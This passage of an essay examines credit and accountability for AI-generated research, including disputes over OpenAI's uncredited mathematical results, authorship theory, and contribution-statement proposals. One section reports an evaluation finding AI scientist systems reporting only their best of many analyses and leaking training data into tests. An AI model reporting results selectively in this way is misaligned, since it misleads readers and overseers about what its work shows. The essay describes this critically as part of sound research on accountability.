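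The company's reason is still serious. If Astra found the arguments, an employee who claimed to have found them would be lying. But that only shows that OpenAI should disclose what the model did. Khanna, Putterman and Song later did so in a few sentences and kept their names on the paper. OpenAI could have credited Astra with the arguments and listed the employees who prepared each manuscript as its contacts. It may have to name some of them anyway to publish in an ACM journal, as Harris points out in *Quick clarification on authorship*.

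### The dispute over earlier work

The first of the ten results concerns how tightly equal balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. OpenAI's proof builds on a method developed by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies, in which a suitable function gives an upper limit on the density. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, was deeply impressed by the result, but two days after the release he complained about its treatment of earlier work in a note titled *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026).

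On the second page of its account of how the ideas came together, OpenAI applied the Mellin transform, a standard way of re-expressing a function, to the functions in the Cohn–Elkies method. It presented this step as the first new idea in the work. According to Miller, the step had already appeared prominently in a 2016 paper that he wrote with a collaborator and that OpenAI did not cite. He also thought the account should have made clear sooner which ideas came from Cohn and his collaborators.

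The 2016 paper was easy to find. It was the first Google result for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" until OpenAI's announcement overtook it about an hour later. Miller suggests that either OpenAI was careless about citations or its model had absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it could no longer identify where an idea came from. He could find no contact email for the work, so he tried to reach the company in other ways. On August 16 he added that he still had no response.

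Another of the ten results extends Henry Yuen's 2016 theorem on quantum games. Unlike some other experts, Yuen received a write-up a couple of days before the release. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), he says he is pleased that the new proof starts where his paper left off, but disappointed by the writing, which dwells on routine setup and introduces the crucial step deep in the paper without emphasis.

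Miller made his most serious charge in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, where he argues that OpenAI effectively plagiarized his research and says the problem looks "completely systematic" and "points to research misconduct". The headline refers to "experts", but Miller is the only expert the article quotes as calling it misconduct.

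Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, had a milder complaint about a different result. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, meaning that simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way. Astra constructed a group that isn't. Fournier-Facio and his colleagues found that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The company's announcement had claimed that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", but the two papers suggested otherwise. Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas correctly in their paper. He blamed the company's "big PR machine", which in his view wants to sound impressive and doesn't care about complete accuracy.

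An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. The company planned "small updates" to the paper that week and described them as normal academic practice. It also removed the "no progress" claim from its announcement, which now describes each result as resolving or making substantial progress on "a long-standing open problem".

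In support of the misconduct charge, Miller describes a specific overlap that a single search would have revealed. His claim that the problem is systematic has less support, because he stopped reading after about two pages. However, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood had raised a similar concern about the unit distance proof in May, telling Scientific American in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that very similar ideas in the literature had gone uncredited. She said it would be "professional malpractice" for a human to know of those results and not credit them.

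Wood's comment gave OpenAI a public warning more than two months before it released the ten results, so surprise is a weaker excuse for the omission. But a missing citation alone is not enough for a finding of misconduct under the US federal rule, and Fournier-Facio's account suggests that OpenAI's mathematicians were trying to credit people properly in at least one of the papers. The rule may not apply to OpenAI at all, so it is unclear who could have ruled on Miller's charge.

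It would also be hard to prove where the idea came from. Miller is confident that OpenAI trained its models on his paper, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data. Elchanan Mossel (2026) argues in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that it is very hard to tell a model's reasoning from plagiarism while both the training data and the transcript of the interaction remain opaque. Yuen found the narration OpenAI released with his result interesting but opaque. How the model reached the idea may not matter much for Miller's purposes, because he published it first, and a human author who reinvented it would still have to cite him after learning of his paper.

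### Correctness, attribution and publicity

OpenAI promised to take responsibility for the correctness of its proofs, but its critics had mostly accepted that the proofs were correct. Miller complained mainly about attribution, and Fournier-Facio mainly about publicity. A company can keep OpenAI's promise and still fail to credit the people whose ideas it used. Even if all its theorems and citations are right, it can exaggerate the achievement in a press release.

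Correctness was also the easiest of these to promise. OpenAI had formalized all ten arguments in Lean, so Yuen presumed the quantum proof was right before he understood it. Attribution is harder to promise because someone who knows the field has to search the literature, recognize an old idea in new notation and decide whether it deserves a citation. The people who write a publicity announcement may not have read the papers it describes, and the mathematicians who wrote those papers may not be able to stop it.

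Each kind of failure also harms different people. A false theorem mostly harms those who build on it, a missing citation harms the earlier author, and an exaggerated announcement misleads the public about what the model can do. When a company says it takes responsibility for a result, readers therefore need to know which of these failures it means. The academics who verified "originality" and "references" covered attribution explicitly. OpenAI's spokesperson came close by invoking the standards expected of human mathematicians, which certainly include citing earlier work, but correctness was the only thing the company said it took responsibility for.

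A larger dispute in September involved the same gap. OpenAI announced that an internal model had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about his progress with Alpöge on a related problem and then adopted their method. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck denied this and said OpenAI "did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models". The method, called forcing, came from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Lean certified OpenAI's proof, but that doesn't establish what the company knew or when. The evidence for that would be in internal records that OpenAI controls.

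### Outsiders repair the write-ups

OpenAI published a much larger release on October 6, with 372 results according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). About a third came with formal proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Moshkovitz had worked toward proving the conjecture for many years. In messages Aaronson published, she wrote that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and that its citations were "often irrelevant and confusing".

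Aaronson reports that OpenAI released the results on the recommendation of an advisory group that included Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. The Association for Human Mathematics replies in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that the same group had first advised AI companies not to test advanced mathematical problems on internal models at all. Both accounts could be true, since the group may have opposed producing such results but preferred that OpenAI publish the ones it already had. The association also objects to the release of more than 700 files at once, calling it "a demonstration of power" rather than scholarship, and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company.

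On October 24, Abhinav Nellore, Johannes Schmitt, Soledad Villar and Rachel Ward announced a volunteer project to revise OpenAI's write-ups in a guest post on Terence Tao's blog. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) explain in *oai-math-revised* that the write-ups can be difficult to understand and their citations can be incomplete. They invite students, postdocs, professors and enthusiasts to take part, and are looking for people to administer the project and review revisions in particular fields.

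OpenAI had more or less asked for this in August, when it said it hoped mathematicians would place its results in context. A reasonable case for the arrangement is that specialists know the earlier literature better than the company does and will understand the proofs better after rewriting them. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding is the goal of academic mathematics and that answers are not its primary value. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the later work that a shortcut creates, and a correct proof that nobody can follow creates a lot of that work.

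Authors normally owe it to their readers to correct their papers and credit earlier work. OpenAI decided what to publish and when, but volunteers are doing some of the correcting, and they cannot slow the releases down. If each result needed 40 hours of revision, all 372 would take 14,880 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. Because OpenAI doesn't pay for this work, it has little reason to consider how long corrections will take before its next release.

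The revisions could also introduce errors. A volunteer might break an argument while simplifying it, or credit the wrong person for an idea. OpenAI's promise in August concerned manuscripts that its own staff had helped prepare, so it may not cover a version that somebody else rewrote. If the project publishes its reviewers' names, a reader who finds a mistake in a revised paper will at least know which mathematician checked it. The unit distance paper is signed only "OpenAI", which does not identify who checked it.

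## Whether praise and blame should fall on the same party

In August 2026 OpenAI accepted responsibility for the correctness of its model's proofs but declined credit for the arguments. Journals, by contrast, give an author credit only if she can also answer for the work. They mostly take this principle for granted, which leaves open whether the people who deserve praise for a result must also take the blame when it fails.

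### The credit–blame asymmetry

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that using AI makes credit harder to earn but doesn't make blame easier to avoid. They reason that a person deserves credit for a good outcome only if she made some effort, showed some talent or made some sacrifice for it, whereas she can deserve blame for a bad outcome she did not intend if she was reckless or negligent. A language model can do nearly all the skilled work of writing a text, but the person who publishes it can still be careless.

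Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot for a leaflet about a new medicine and puts it in her waiting room unread. If the leaflet is excellent, she deserves thanks for having the idea, but not much praise as a medical writer. If it gives the wrong dose and a patient falls ill, she can't excuse herself by saying she hardly worked on it, because she was wrong to put it out unread.

The example shows that someone can be answerable for work that earns her little credit, but not that someone can deserve credit for work she need not answer for, which is what journals deny. Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept the journals' conclusion about AI. They think a model can arguably meet the first two of ICMJE's criteria but not the one about accountability, so they would acknowledge it without listing it as an author. Their argument raises more of a problem for some human authors, because someone who did little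 besides prompt a model would be accountable for the paper without having earned authorship.

One objection is that the human often does more than prompt. Someone has to choose a problem worth solving and recognize a good answer, and both can take years of training. Porsdam Mann and colleagues themselves used ChatGPT to produce a brainstorming document, then wrote their own manuscript using some of its themes. It would be odd to deny them credit for the argument because of that.

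This objection matters more for some projects than for others. The Anthropic employee who asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis needed little skill to choose it, because mathematicians had considered it important for more than a century. In the kidney study, judging the answer was the hard part, and a researcher who spotted the duplicates would have earned credit.

The person who sets a project's direction may not make the choices that matter most when something goes wrong. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) traces how people and AI systems shape a project's goals as they work together, rather than who wrote which words. Ye summarizes the findings as suggesting that AI may have limited influence on the overall direction but more on detailed requirements and small decisions, which users do not always notice. How to match patients to records is one such decision. The kidney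 researcher could have chosen the topic herself, and deserved credit for that, without knowing that the agent had made a choice about duplicates.

Another objection is that science also rewards luck. An astronomer who happens to point her telescope at the right patch of sky may get a comet named after her. Porsdam Mann and colleagues could reply that this is a custom for recording who was first, and is little evidence of what she deserves. If so, journals could keep crediting people who prompt a model successfully, to encourage discoveries, while admitting that some of them did little to earn praise.

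### Gaps in responsibility and achievement

The asymmetry applies when someone has been careless, but sometimes everyone has been careful. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict or control what such a machine will do, so it may be unfair to hold either responsible. The kidney researcher might have done every check her field expects, and the developer might have tested the agent thoroughly, but the agent could still have counted patients twice in a way nobody could have foreseen. Doctors would then have changed their prescriptions because of a false result, and nobody would deserve the blame.

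Not everyone agrees that such gaps exist. Porsdam Mann and colleagues note that some people trace responsibility back to designers and controllers under existing moral and legal standards. For example, someone decided to give the agent the patient records, and someone decided how much checking was enough. Those decisions can be negligent, but they can also be sensible and turn out badly through bad luck, so tracing them will not always identify someone to blame.

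In 2021, the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm described a matching achievement gap, which opens when AI produces something valuable but no human did enough for it to count as their achievement. Both also worked on the asymmetry paper, which warns that people may end up supervising or maintaining systems that do the skilled work they once got credit for. The minimum spanning tree paper came close to describing this situation when it said that AI had generated the main ideas, although the researchers can still claim credit for the checking and the explanation.

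Someone can fill an accountability gap by promising in advance to answer for whatever an agent does, which means investigating complaints and correcting errors even when she is not to blame. Nobody can fill an achievement gap this way, because agreeing to accept a medal does not make a person deserve it. This gives institutions a good reason to let a party be accountable for the work without also giving that party the credit.

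### Reasons to keep credit and accountability together

Many people think that whoever benefits from something should also bear its burdens. Cohen Ganot's proposal to make AI developers co-authors relies on a version of this idea. The idea seems fair because otherwise a company could collect the rewards when its research succeeds and leave others with the losses when it fails.

But benefit alone can't determine who is accountable. If the blood-pressure drug had really slowed kidney disease, patients would have gained the most, and nobody thinks they should therefore answer for the mistake. Holding the party that benefits accountable is more convincing when it also made the choices that created the risk. But that party may not claim any credit, as with OpenAI's ten results, so a rule based only on bylines would miss much of what the party gained.

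A second reason to keep the roles together is that readers take a name on a paper as a sign that somebody has checked the work and will answer questions about it. If the name conveyed only credit, their reason for trusting the paper would no longer hold. Journals could label the roles separately, as film credits do. Viewers don't assume that a film's composer is responsible for the safety of the stunts. However, the labels on a paper are easy to lose, because a study that cites the kidney paper will repeat the authors' names in its reference list and leave out any note about who was accountable.

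The most serious worry is that people will have to answer for work they could not control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The name comes from the crumple zone that protects a car's driver in a crash, but here the technological system is protected at the operator's expense.

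One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up during a stall, although the correct response is to push it down. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, so at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The stall warning made things worse because it stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and started again whenever a pilot began to correct the angle.

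All 228 people on board died. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and was starting to replace the sensors on that model. US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. Elish points out that this rule has not changed for decades, while autopilots have taken over much of the flying.

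Elish does not claim that operators are blameless. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

A researcher who must sign an agent's paper without access to the raw data could easily become a moral crumple zone. Giving her more credit would not help much, because she still wouldn't have the data. People can also be accountable for work they get no credit for, as long as they have enough power over it. An auditor gets no credit for a company's profits, but can answer for its accounts because he can refuse to approve them. Elish's cases therefore support tying accountability to control more than tying it to credit. Credit may still help indirectly,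 since someone who expects to share the praise has a reason to insist on seeing the data. Someone offered only the blame has good reason to refuse the role or ask for much higher pay.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a computerized radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. The *New York Times* attributed them to a "Computer Mistake" in a headline. Elish notes that patients' reports of pain were the technician's only sign of the malfunction. The public also learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of investigation had already found the manufacturer at fault. Research errors often come to light slowly too, which gives investigators time to look beyond the nearest human. However, a paper lists its authors by name, which makes them easy to blame.

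### Could an AI system answer for its own work?

If an AI system could answer for its errors, it could perhaps also receive the credit, and praise and blame would fall on the same party. In the psychology study *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants imagined something similar when they used a slider to show whether they or an AI teammate should take most of the punishment for an outcome. They could easily assign it all to the AI, but it is much harder to say what that punishment would be.

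A sanction can compensate whoever was harmed, discourage people from repeating the conduct, or stop them from continuing it. A model owns nothing, so it cannot compensate anyone. A threat deters only someone who remembers it and cares about the loss, and there is little reason to think this was true of the agent in the kidney study, which stopped running once it had finished the report.

The developer can withdraw or retrain a model, which may prevent more errors than punishing a person would. But this is closer to repairing faulty brakes than to holding anyone accountable, and the developer has to do it. It is also unclear what to punish, since thousands of copies of the same model may be running at once.

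Legal personhood could solve the problem of compensation. A legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts and be sued. Companies are legal persons although they have no feelings, so an AI system would not need feelings either. A law could require each system to have its own insurance or a fund, and the patients in the kidney case could claim from it without proving that any human had been careless, which would help when there is a responsibility gap.

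In an address at the Vatican on October 30, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV (2026) said that machines are tools, which have no experiences and do not know from within what responsibility means. He warned that giving them rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility and leaving people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity". The quotation is from the English text that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) published in *Report from the Vatican*.

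The point about experience is not decisive on its own, because a company has no experiences either. But a company has directors and employees who can feel ashamed or lose their jobs, while an AI system has nobody comparable inside it. The warning about a faceless entity is stronger. A developer could use a poorly funded AI system to shield itself from the people it harms, much as a parent company can hide behind a subsidiary with no money.

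A law could prevent this by setting a minimum size for the fund. But the money would still have to come from the developer or the user, and the law could instead require them to buy insurance, without making the model a legal person. Companies can be hard to reach too, as Miller found when he tried to contact OpenAI about his missing citation. Leo also called for independent oversight and remedies for harm, and both would help when a company does not reply.

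All this could change if an AI system kept its memories and owned property it cared about losing, because it could then at least respond to a threat of punishment. People would have to ask whether punishing the system was fair to it, and they would still need someone able to enforce the punishment.

### How people assign credit and blame

Several of the philosophers behind the asymmetry argument later tested it on the public. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) analyzed answers from 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read a story about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Robin used an ordinary language model, a model personalized by training on Robin's earlier writing, or no AI. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation, and participants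 rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

The table shows how the average ratings differed, in points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Country | Credit: ordinary model compared with no AI | Credit: personalized model compared with ordinary | Blame: ordinary model compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | +14.3* | +11.4* |
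| United States | −24.7* | +17.6* | +5.5 |
| China | −11.8* | +5.1 | −3.1 |
| Singapore | no data | +17.6* | no data |

Robin clearly got less credit when using an ordinary model than when using no AI. The loss was 0.74 standard deviations in Britain, 0.96 in the United States and 0.59 in China. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. A programming error spoiled the no-AI ratings from Singapore. Robin got about as much credit with a personalized model as with no AI, even though the personalized model took no more work on the post itself than the ordinary one. Some participants explained that the output drew on Robin's own earlier ideas.

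The results for blame fit the theory less well. It predicts that using AI makes no difference, but British participants blamed Robin more for using either kind of model. The difference among American participants was not significant, though a sample of this size could miss a modest effect. One American participant said, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." Chinese participants blamed Robin slightly more for using the personalized model than the ordinary one, but that difference was no longer significant once Earp and colleagues controlled for factors such as experience with language models.

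In every version of the story, participants gave more blame for the bad post than credit for the good one. This was true even when Robin used no AI, so AI cannot be the whole explanation. Earp and colleagues also caution that credit and blame were measured on different scales, which makes direct comparison questionable. Robin only skims the post in every version, so the experiment shows how people judge a careless user of AI. They might judge someone who checked thoroughly but missed an error quite differently.

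In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) looked more closely at what earns credit. They asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine writing something at work, half of them with an AI system and the rest with a colleague, and to choose how to divide the authorship. On average, participants gave a colleague an acknowledgment for correcting spelling and grammar, but gave an AI system no credit for the same help. A colleague who wrote half the text became an equal author, while an AI system that did the same became a secondary author. Both colleagues and AI systems received secondary authorship for adding new ideas.

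When the AI system wrote everything, participants made it the primary author but kept some credit for themselves. They kept more when they had asked for the text than when the system produced it unprompted. People therefore seem to regard asking as a contribution, which gives some support to the view that choosing a problem deserves credit. *Who Shaped What?* (2026) reviews similar research and concludes that people judge creative contributions by originality, effort and control as well as by the amount of activity.

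Participants in the study by He and colleagues were willing to make an AI system an author, which publishers forbid. But they all worked for one company, and almost a third developed, designed or studied generative AI for their job. The researchers asked them about workplace writing, not scientific discoveries, and did not ask who should answer for mistakes.

Surveys like these can help a journal predict how readers will react to a byline, or whether researchers will lose credit for being honest about AI, but they cannot establish what anyone deserves. Although British participants blamed Robin more for using AI and Chinese participants did not, it would be strange to conclude that the same careless act is worse in Britain. Agreement about blame also would not settle whom a journal should make answerable. Even if everyone blamed the kidney researcher, the patients would still need someone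 who has the records and knows how to rerun the analysis.

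## Contribution statements and guarantors

In the 1990s, medical editors discussed naming someone to answer for each study. In *When Authorship Fails* (1997), Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed that journals replace the list of authors with a list of contributors that describes what each person did. Some contributors would also be guarantors, who answer for the whole work.

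### What the proposal was meant to fix

Bylines on medical papers had grown longer and research teams more specialized, so readers could no longer tell who had done what. Some senior doctors appeared as authors after doing almost nothing, while writers paid by drug companies did much of the work without being named. The BMJ once published a study whose only author had not analyzed the data. When a paper with many authors turned out to be wrong, each could say that someone else had done the faulty part.

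In *Authorship is dying*, BMJ editor Smith (1997) announced that the journal would publish lists of contributors and guarantors. The Lancet had already begun listing contributors. ICMJE was more cautious. In 1996 its members declined to rewrite their definition of authorship to fit an early version of Rennie's idea, but agreed that journals could ask authors to specify their contributions. They later recommended that editors publish the answers.

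Most journals therefore adopted the contribution statement but kept the byline. Many now use CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles. The *Authorship Principles* of PQ, one journal that uses the list, define "formal analysis" as applying statistical or computational techniques, and "data curation" as managing and annotating research data. The list has no guarantor role. "Validation" comes closest, but someone can check a result without agreeing to answer for it later.

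Journals thus kept the part of the proposal that describes credit and mostly dropped the part that assigns accountability. ICMJE's rule that every author is accountable for all of the work is supposed to make guarantors unnecessary, but a reader with a complaint about a twelve-author paper still doesn't know which author has looked at the whole paper.

### How ATLAS decides who answers

Particle physicists share credit far more widely than medical researchers. The ATLAS collaboration runs a large detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Its paper on the Higgs boson, *Observation of a new particle* (2012), has 24 pages of physics followed by 14 pages of names. Raynaud (2016), in *Collaborative Networks in Particle Physics*, counted 2,932 authors. The list is alphabetical, so physicists cite the paper as "G. Aad et al." Georges Aad was fairly junior at the time, according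 to AIP's *From Lone Genius to Wisdom of the Crowd* (2019).

ATLAS lists its members as authors on every paper based on the detector during their time on the project, according to *Large publishing consortia produce higher citation impact research* (2019). Raynaud quotes an agreement under which funding agencies share the detector's running costs in proportion to how many of their PhD-level scientists qualify as authors. The *Authorship* rules of CMS, the sister experiment, require new members to spend a year in the collaboration and do six months of service work. Both teams list everyone because they see no fair way to split the credit, according to Physics Today's *First joint ATLAS and CMS paper sets record with 5154 authors* (2015).

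Accountability is much more concentrated. *A continuous integration and web framework* (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues, 2020) describes how an ATLAS paper reaches a journal. A small analysis team does the work and writes the draft. An editorial board reviews the analysis and decides whether it is worth publishing. The draft then goes to the whole collaboration twice, with a meeting after each round. After the chair of the publication committee signs it off, it gets a final review from the spokesperson, who leads the collaboration and is "ultimately responsible for the scientific quality" of its results.

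The spokesperson therefore acts as a guarantor without having the title. ATLAS published 755 journal articles between 2010 and 2018, about one every four days. Nobody could reanalyze the data that often, and the spokesperson may delegate the final signature. The arrangement is plausible because other physicists have already examined each paper and the spokesperson can question any of them. A guarantor who is the only human on an agent's paper has no human coauthors to check the work or answer questions about it.

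Outsiders learn little about who did the work. *Fractional Authorship in Nuclear Physics* (2015) shows that the paper template at Fermilab's DØ experiment listed the primary authors for internal review, with an instruction to delete their names before submission. It also reports that some physicists have been unwilling to read papers that carry their own names. In IUPAP (2008), a working group of the International Union of Pure and Applied Physics had suggested giving each paper a public web page with details of individual contributions. AIP doubts that thousands of authors could ever agree on a statement of who did what.

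### Contribution statements for AI

Several recent proposals extend these ideas to AI. Caparelli Piochi, in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), complains that journals treat a grammar check and an autonomous hypothesis generator alike, because they only ask whether authors used AI. The paper proposes four levels instead:

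| Level | What the AI does | Example | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Runs computations that humans specify | AlphaFold predicting a protein's structure | Citation or mention in the methods |
| Assistant | Suggests options, and a human decides | A chatbot used for brainstorming | Acknowledgment with details of the model |
| Collaborator | Generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and a human validates them | AI "co-scientists" | Structured contribution statement |
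| Autonomous discoverer | Carries out the research from start to finish | Autonomous laboratories | Mandatory AI contributor section and human accountability statement |

For the top two levels, Caparelli Piochi recommends that authors state which system they used, what it contributed, how humans validated the work and what limitations they know of. Named people would also sign an accountability statement, each taking responsibility for a specific aspect of the work.

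The accountability statement would tell readers much more than a checkbox does, but dividing responsibility can leave gaps. If one person had answered for the kidney data and another for the statistics, each might have assumed that the other had looked for duplicates. Rennie, Yank and Emanuel wanted guarantors for the whole work for this reason, and the statement would be stronger if it also named a guarantor. Authors would also choose their own level and would have a motive to call a collaborator an assistant.

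Caparelli Piochi would still name humans as authors if an autonomous system made a Nobel-worthy discovery, and compares them to scientists who win prizes for building a telescope. The comparison suits people who build their own systems, but not someone who rents a model from a company and asks it a question.

Other proposals link AI involvement to the roles that journals already use. *Who is responsible when AI helps to write science?* (Braun, 2026), published in *Nature*, proposes a framework called CRediT-AI. According to *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility*, a summary from Braun's institute, IHS, researchers would disclose AI involvement and specify where it shaped human contributions, while remaining responsible for the scientific claims. The similarly named CRediT-AIR, in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026), would also record how extensive and autonomous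 the AI's involvement was. Researchers could then study whether papers with heavy AI use have fewer human co-authors in technical roles.

In mathematics, a role such as "formal analysis" may be too broad to be useful. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), written for information theorists, recommends recording contributions separately for each lemma, construction or counterexample where possible. A theorem can reach grade A-1 if its authors have verified the complete argument themselves. It does not reach that grade if the proof contains even one AI-generated lemma that nobody checked, even if humans wrote the rest. This rule is sensible because a proof with one false lemma may prove nothing.

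### Giving the AI an identity

A contribution statement is less useful if nobody can tell which system it refers to. Clément Vidal and Martin Monperrus designed *AICID* to fix this. It is modeled on ORCID, which has given more than 25 million researchers a permanent identifier. An AI scientist would get an identifier with a public record of its name, model and version, published works, and human operator. The operator would have to log in with their own ORCID, so a journal could trace a faulty paper to a person.

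That link is only as reliable as the identifier it leads to. Vidal and Monperrus acknowledge that AI identities have managed to register on existing systems meant for humans. The operator decides when a new model counts as a new AI scientist, so an agent with several retractions could be given a new identifier with no retractions, although a careful editor could still look up the operator's other agents. Registering an agent doesn't mean that the operator has read its papers, and the proposal sets no limit on how many agents one person may register.

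*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) comes closest to the 1997 proposal. King, who helped build the robot scientist Adam, thinks an AI system deserves substantive credit if it supplied the essential idea and the discovery would probably not have happened without it. King would give the system a permanent, citable identity in the list of contributors, but keep human guarantors for the paper's integrity.

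King also asks more of the humans than most other schemes do. Before switching on an autonomous system, an institution would draw up a "responsibility map" stating who may authorize each kind of experiment, who can suspend the system, who verifies its conclusions and who investigates failures. King warns that a nominal approver at the end of the process "can create an illusion of accountability without genuine review". To review the work properly, an approver needs information, time, authority and competence. These requirements overlap with the questions about what an answerable party knows and can stop. The time available for each paper depends on how many the approver has to handle.

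In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) objects to calling these systems scientists. In Pennock's view, the human scientists must oversee the agents carefully, disclose what they contributed and answer questions about the research. King's guarantors would do much the same, so Pennock and King disagree mainly about whether the machine deserves recognition.

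### Answering for the validation procedure

A guarantor may be unable to explain how a model reached its conclusion. Suppose a model predicts that a compound will kill a dangerous bacterium, and nobody can work out what the prediction was based on. Caparelli Piochi suggests that the authors should then answer for the tests they designed and carried out to validate the prediction, not for the model's internal logic. They would also have to be honest about the limits of those tests and take responsibility for deciding to publish despite any remaining doubt.

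*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* offers a reasonable answer to the opacity of AI models, drawing on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how scientists arrive at an idea and how they justify it. The chemist August Kekulé said that he found the structure of benzene in a dream, and nobody rejected the structure for that reason. If laboratory tests show that a compound proposed by an AI model kills a bacterium, the authors can defend that claim without understanding the model.

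In the kidney case, though, rerunning the code would have reproduced the error, because it would have counted the same patients twice. If the researcher's field accepted a partial rerun as sufficient, nobody would be accountable for the errors it missed.

A protocol that examines only the final result can also miss how the agent found it. If an agent tests 1,000 useless drugs at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will appear to work by chance, and it may report only the best one. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* describes an evaluation that found this kind of selection in two open-source AI scientist systems, along with data leaking from training into testing. Readers of the finished papers could easily miss these faults, and detecting them required the logs and code. Testing the chosen drug on new patients would catch many such false results, but it is expensive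 and authors might skip it.

Testing cannot show whether an idea was already in someone else's paper. OpenAI's proofs passed an exceptionally strict check in Lean, but this did not address Stephen Miller's complaint about missing credit. The guarantor would therefore have to promise a literature search separately.

*Beyond AI disclosure* (Tursunbayeva, 2026) sets a stricter test that requires a named human to be able to reconstruct and defend every claim. The researcher would have caught the kidney error by trying to reconstruct how the agent matched patients to records. But the test might exclude the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that fills more than 250,000 pages, unless relying on a proof checker counts as defending it.

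Mirończuk offers a middle standard, where how much an author must understand depends on what she uses the output for. An author who uses a model to collect possible references, then assesses each one herself and doesn't treat the list as complete, has delegated a routine task. If she uses the same list to determine which studies count as evidence, she has delegated part of her judgment and must be able to defend the selection. This seems the best of the three standards for a guarantor, because it requires the most understanding where an error would change the paper's conclusions.

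### A sample record

If a journal had combined these proposals, a record for the kidney paper might have looked like this. All the details are invented, including the researcher's name.

| Part of the work | Who or what did it | Human check before submission |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | The AI agent proposed the hypothesis after searching the patient records | Dr. Novak compared it with earlier studies of the drug |
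| Data curation | The hospital exported the records, and the agent matched them to patients | None |
| Formal analysis | The agent wrote and ran all the code | Dr. Novak reran the main comparison and got the same result |
| Writing – original draft | The agent | Dr. Novak revised the text and opened every reference |

- **AI system:** agent name, model version, dates of use and AICID; operated by Dr. Novak.
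- **Analyses tried:** 340, of which the paper reports three.
- **Evidence kept:** prompts, code, logs and rejected analyses, which the hospital will store for ten years.
- **Guarantor:** Dr. Novak answers for the whole paper, including the parts without a human check. She has access to the original patient records and will investigate complaints.

The most useful entry is "None", which means that nobody checked the matching. A referee who saw it could have asked about duplicate patients before any doctor changed a prescription. Dr. Novak might also have spent an afternoon checking the matching rather than sign a statement that nobody had.

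She could not have filled in the record reliably from memory a year later. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, therefore recommends that researchers keep a short record of which choices AI shaped as they work. King would scale the paperwork to the importance of the AI's contribution, so correcting spelling would require far less than generating a hypothesis.

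### How often researchers disclose AI use

All these schemes depend on authors saying what the AI did. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026), a mathematician at Ghent University, checked how many do so in two fields, classical analysis and representation theory. De Bie opened all 152 new papers in those categories on the preprint server arXiv from September 14 to 18, 2026, which had about 300 authors in total.

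| What the paper stated about AI | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 55.9% |
| Authors did not use AI | 6 | 3.9% |
| Authors used AI only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| Authors used AI for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

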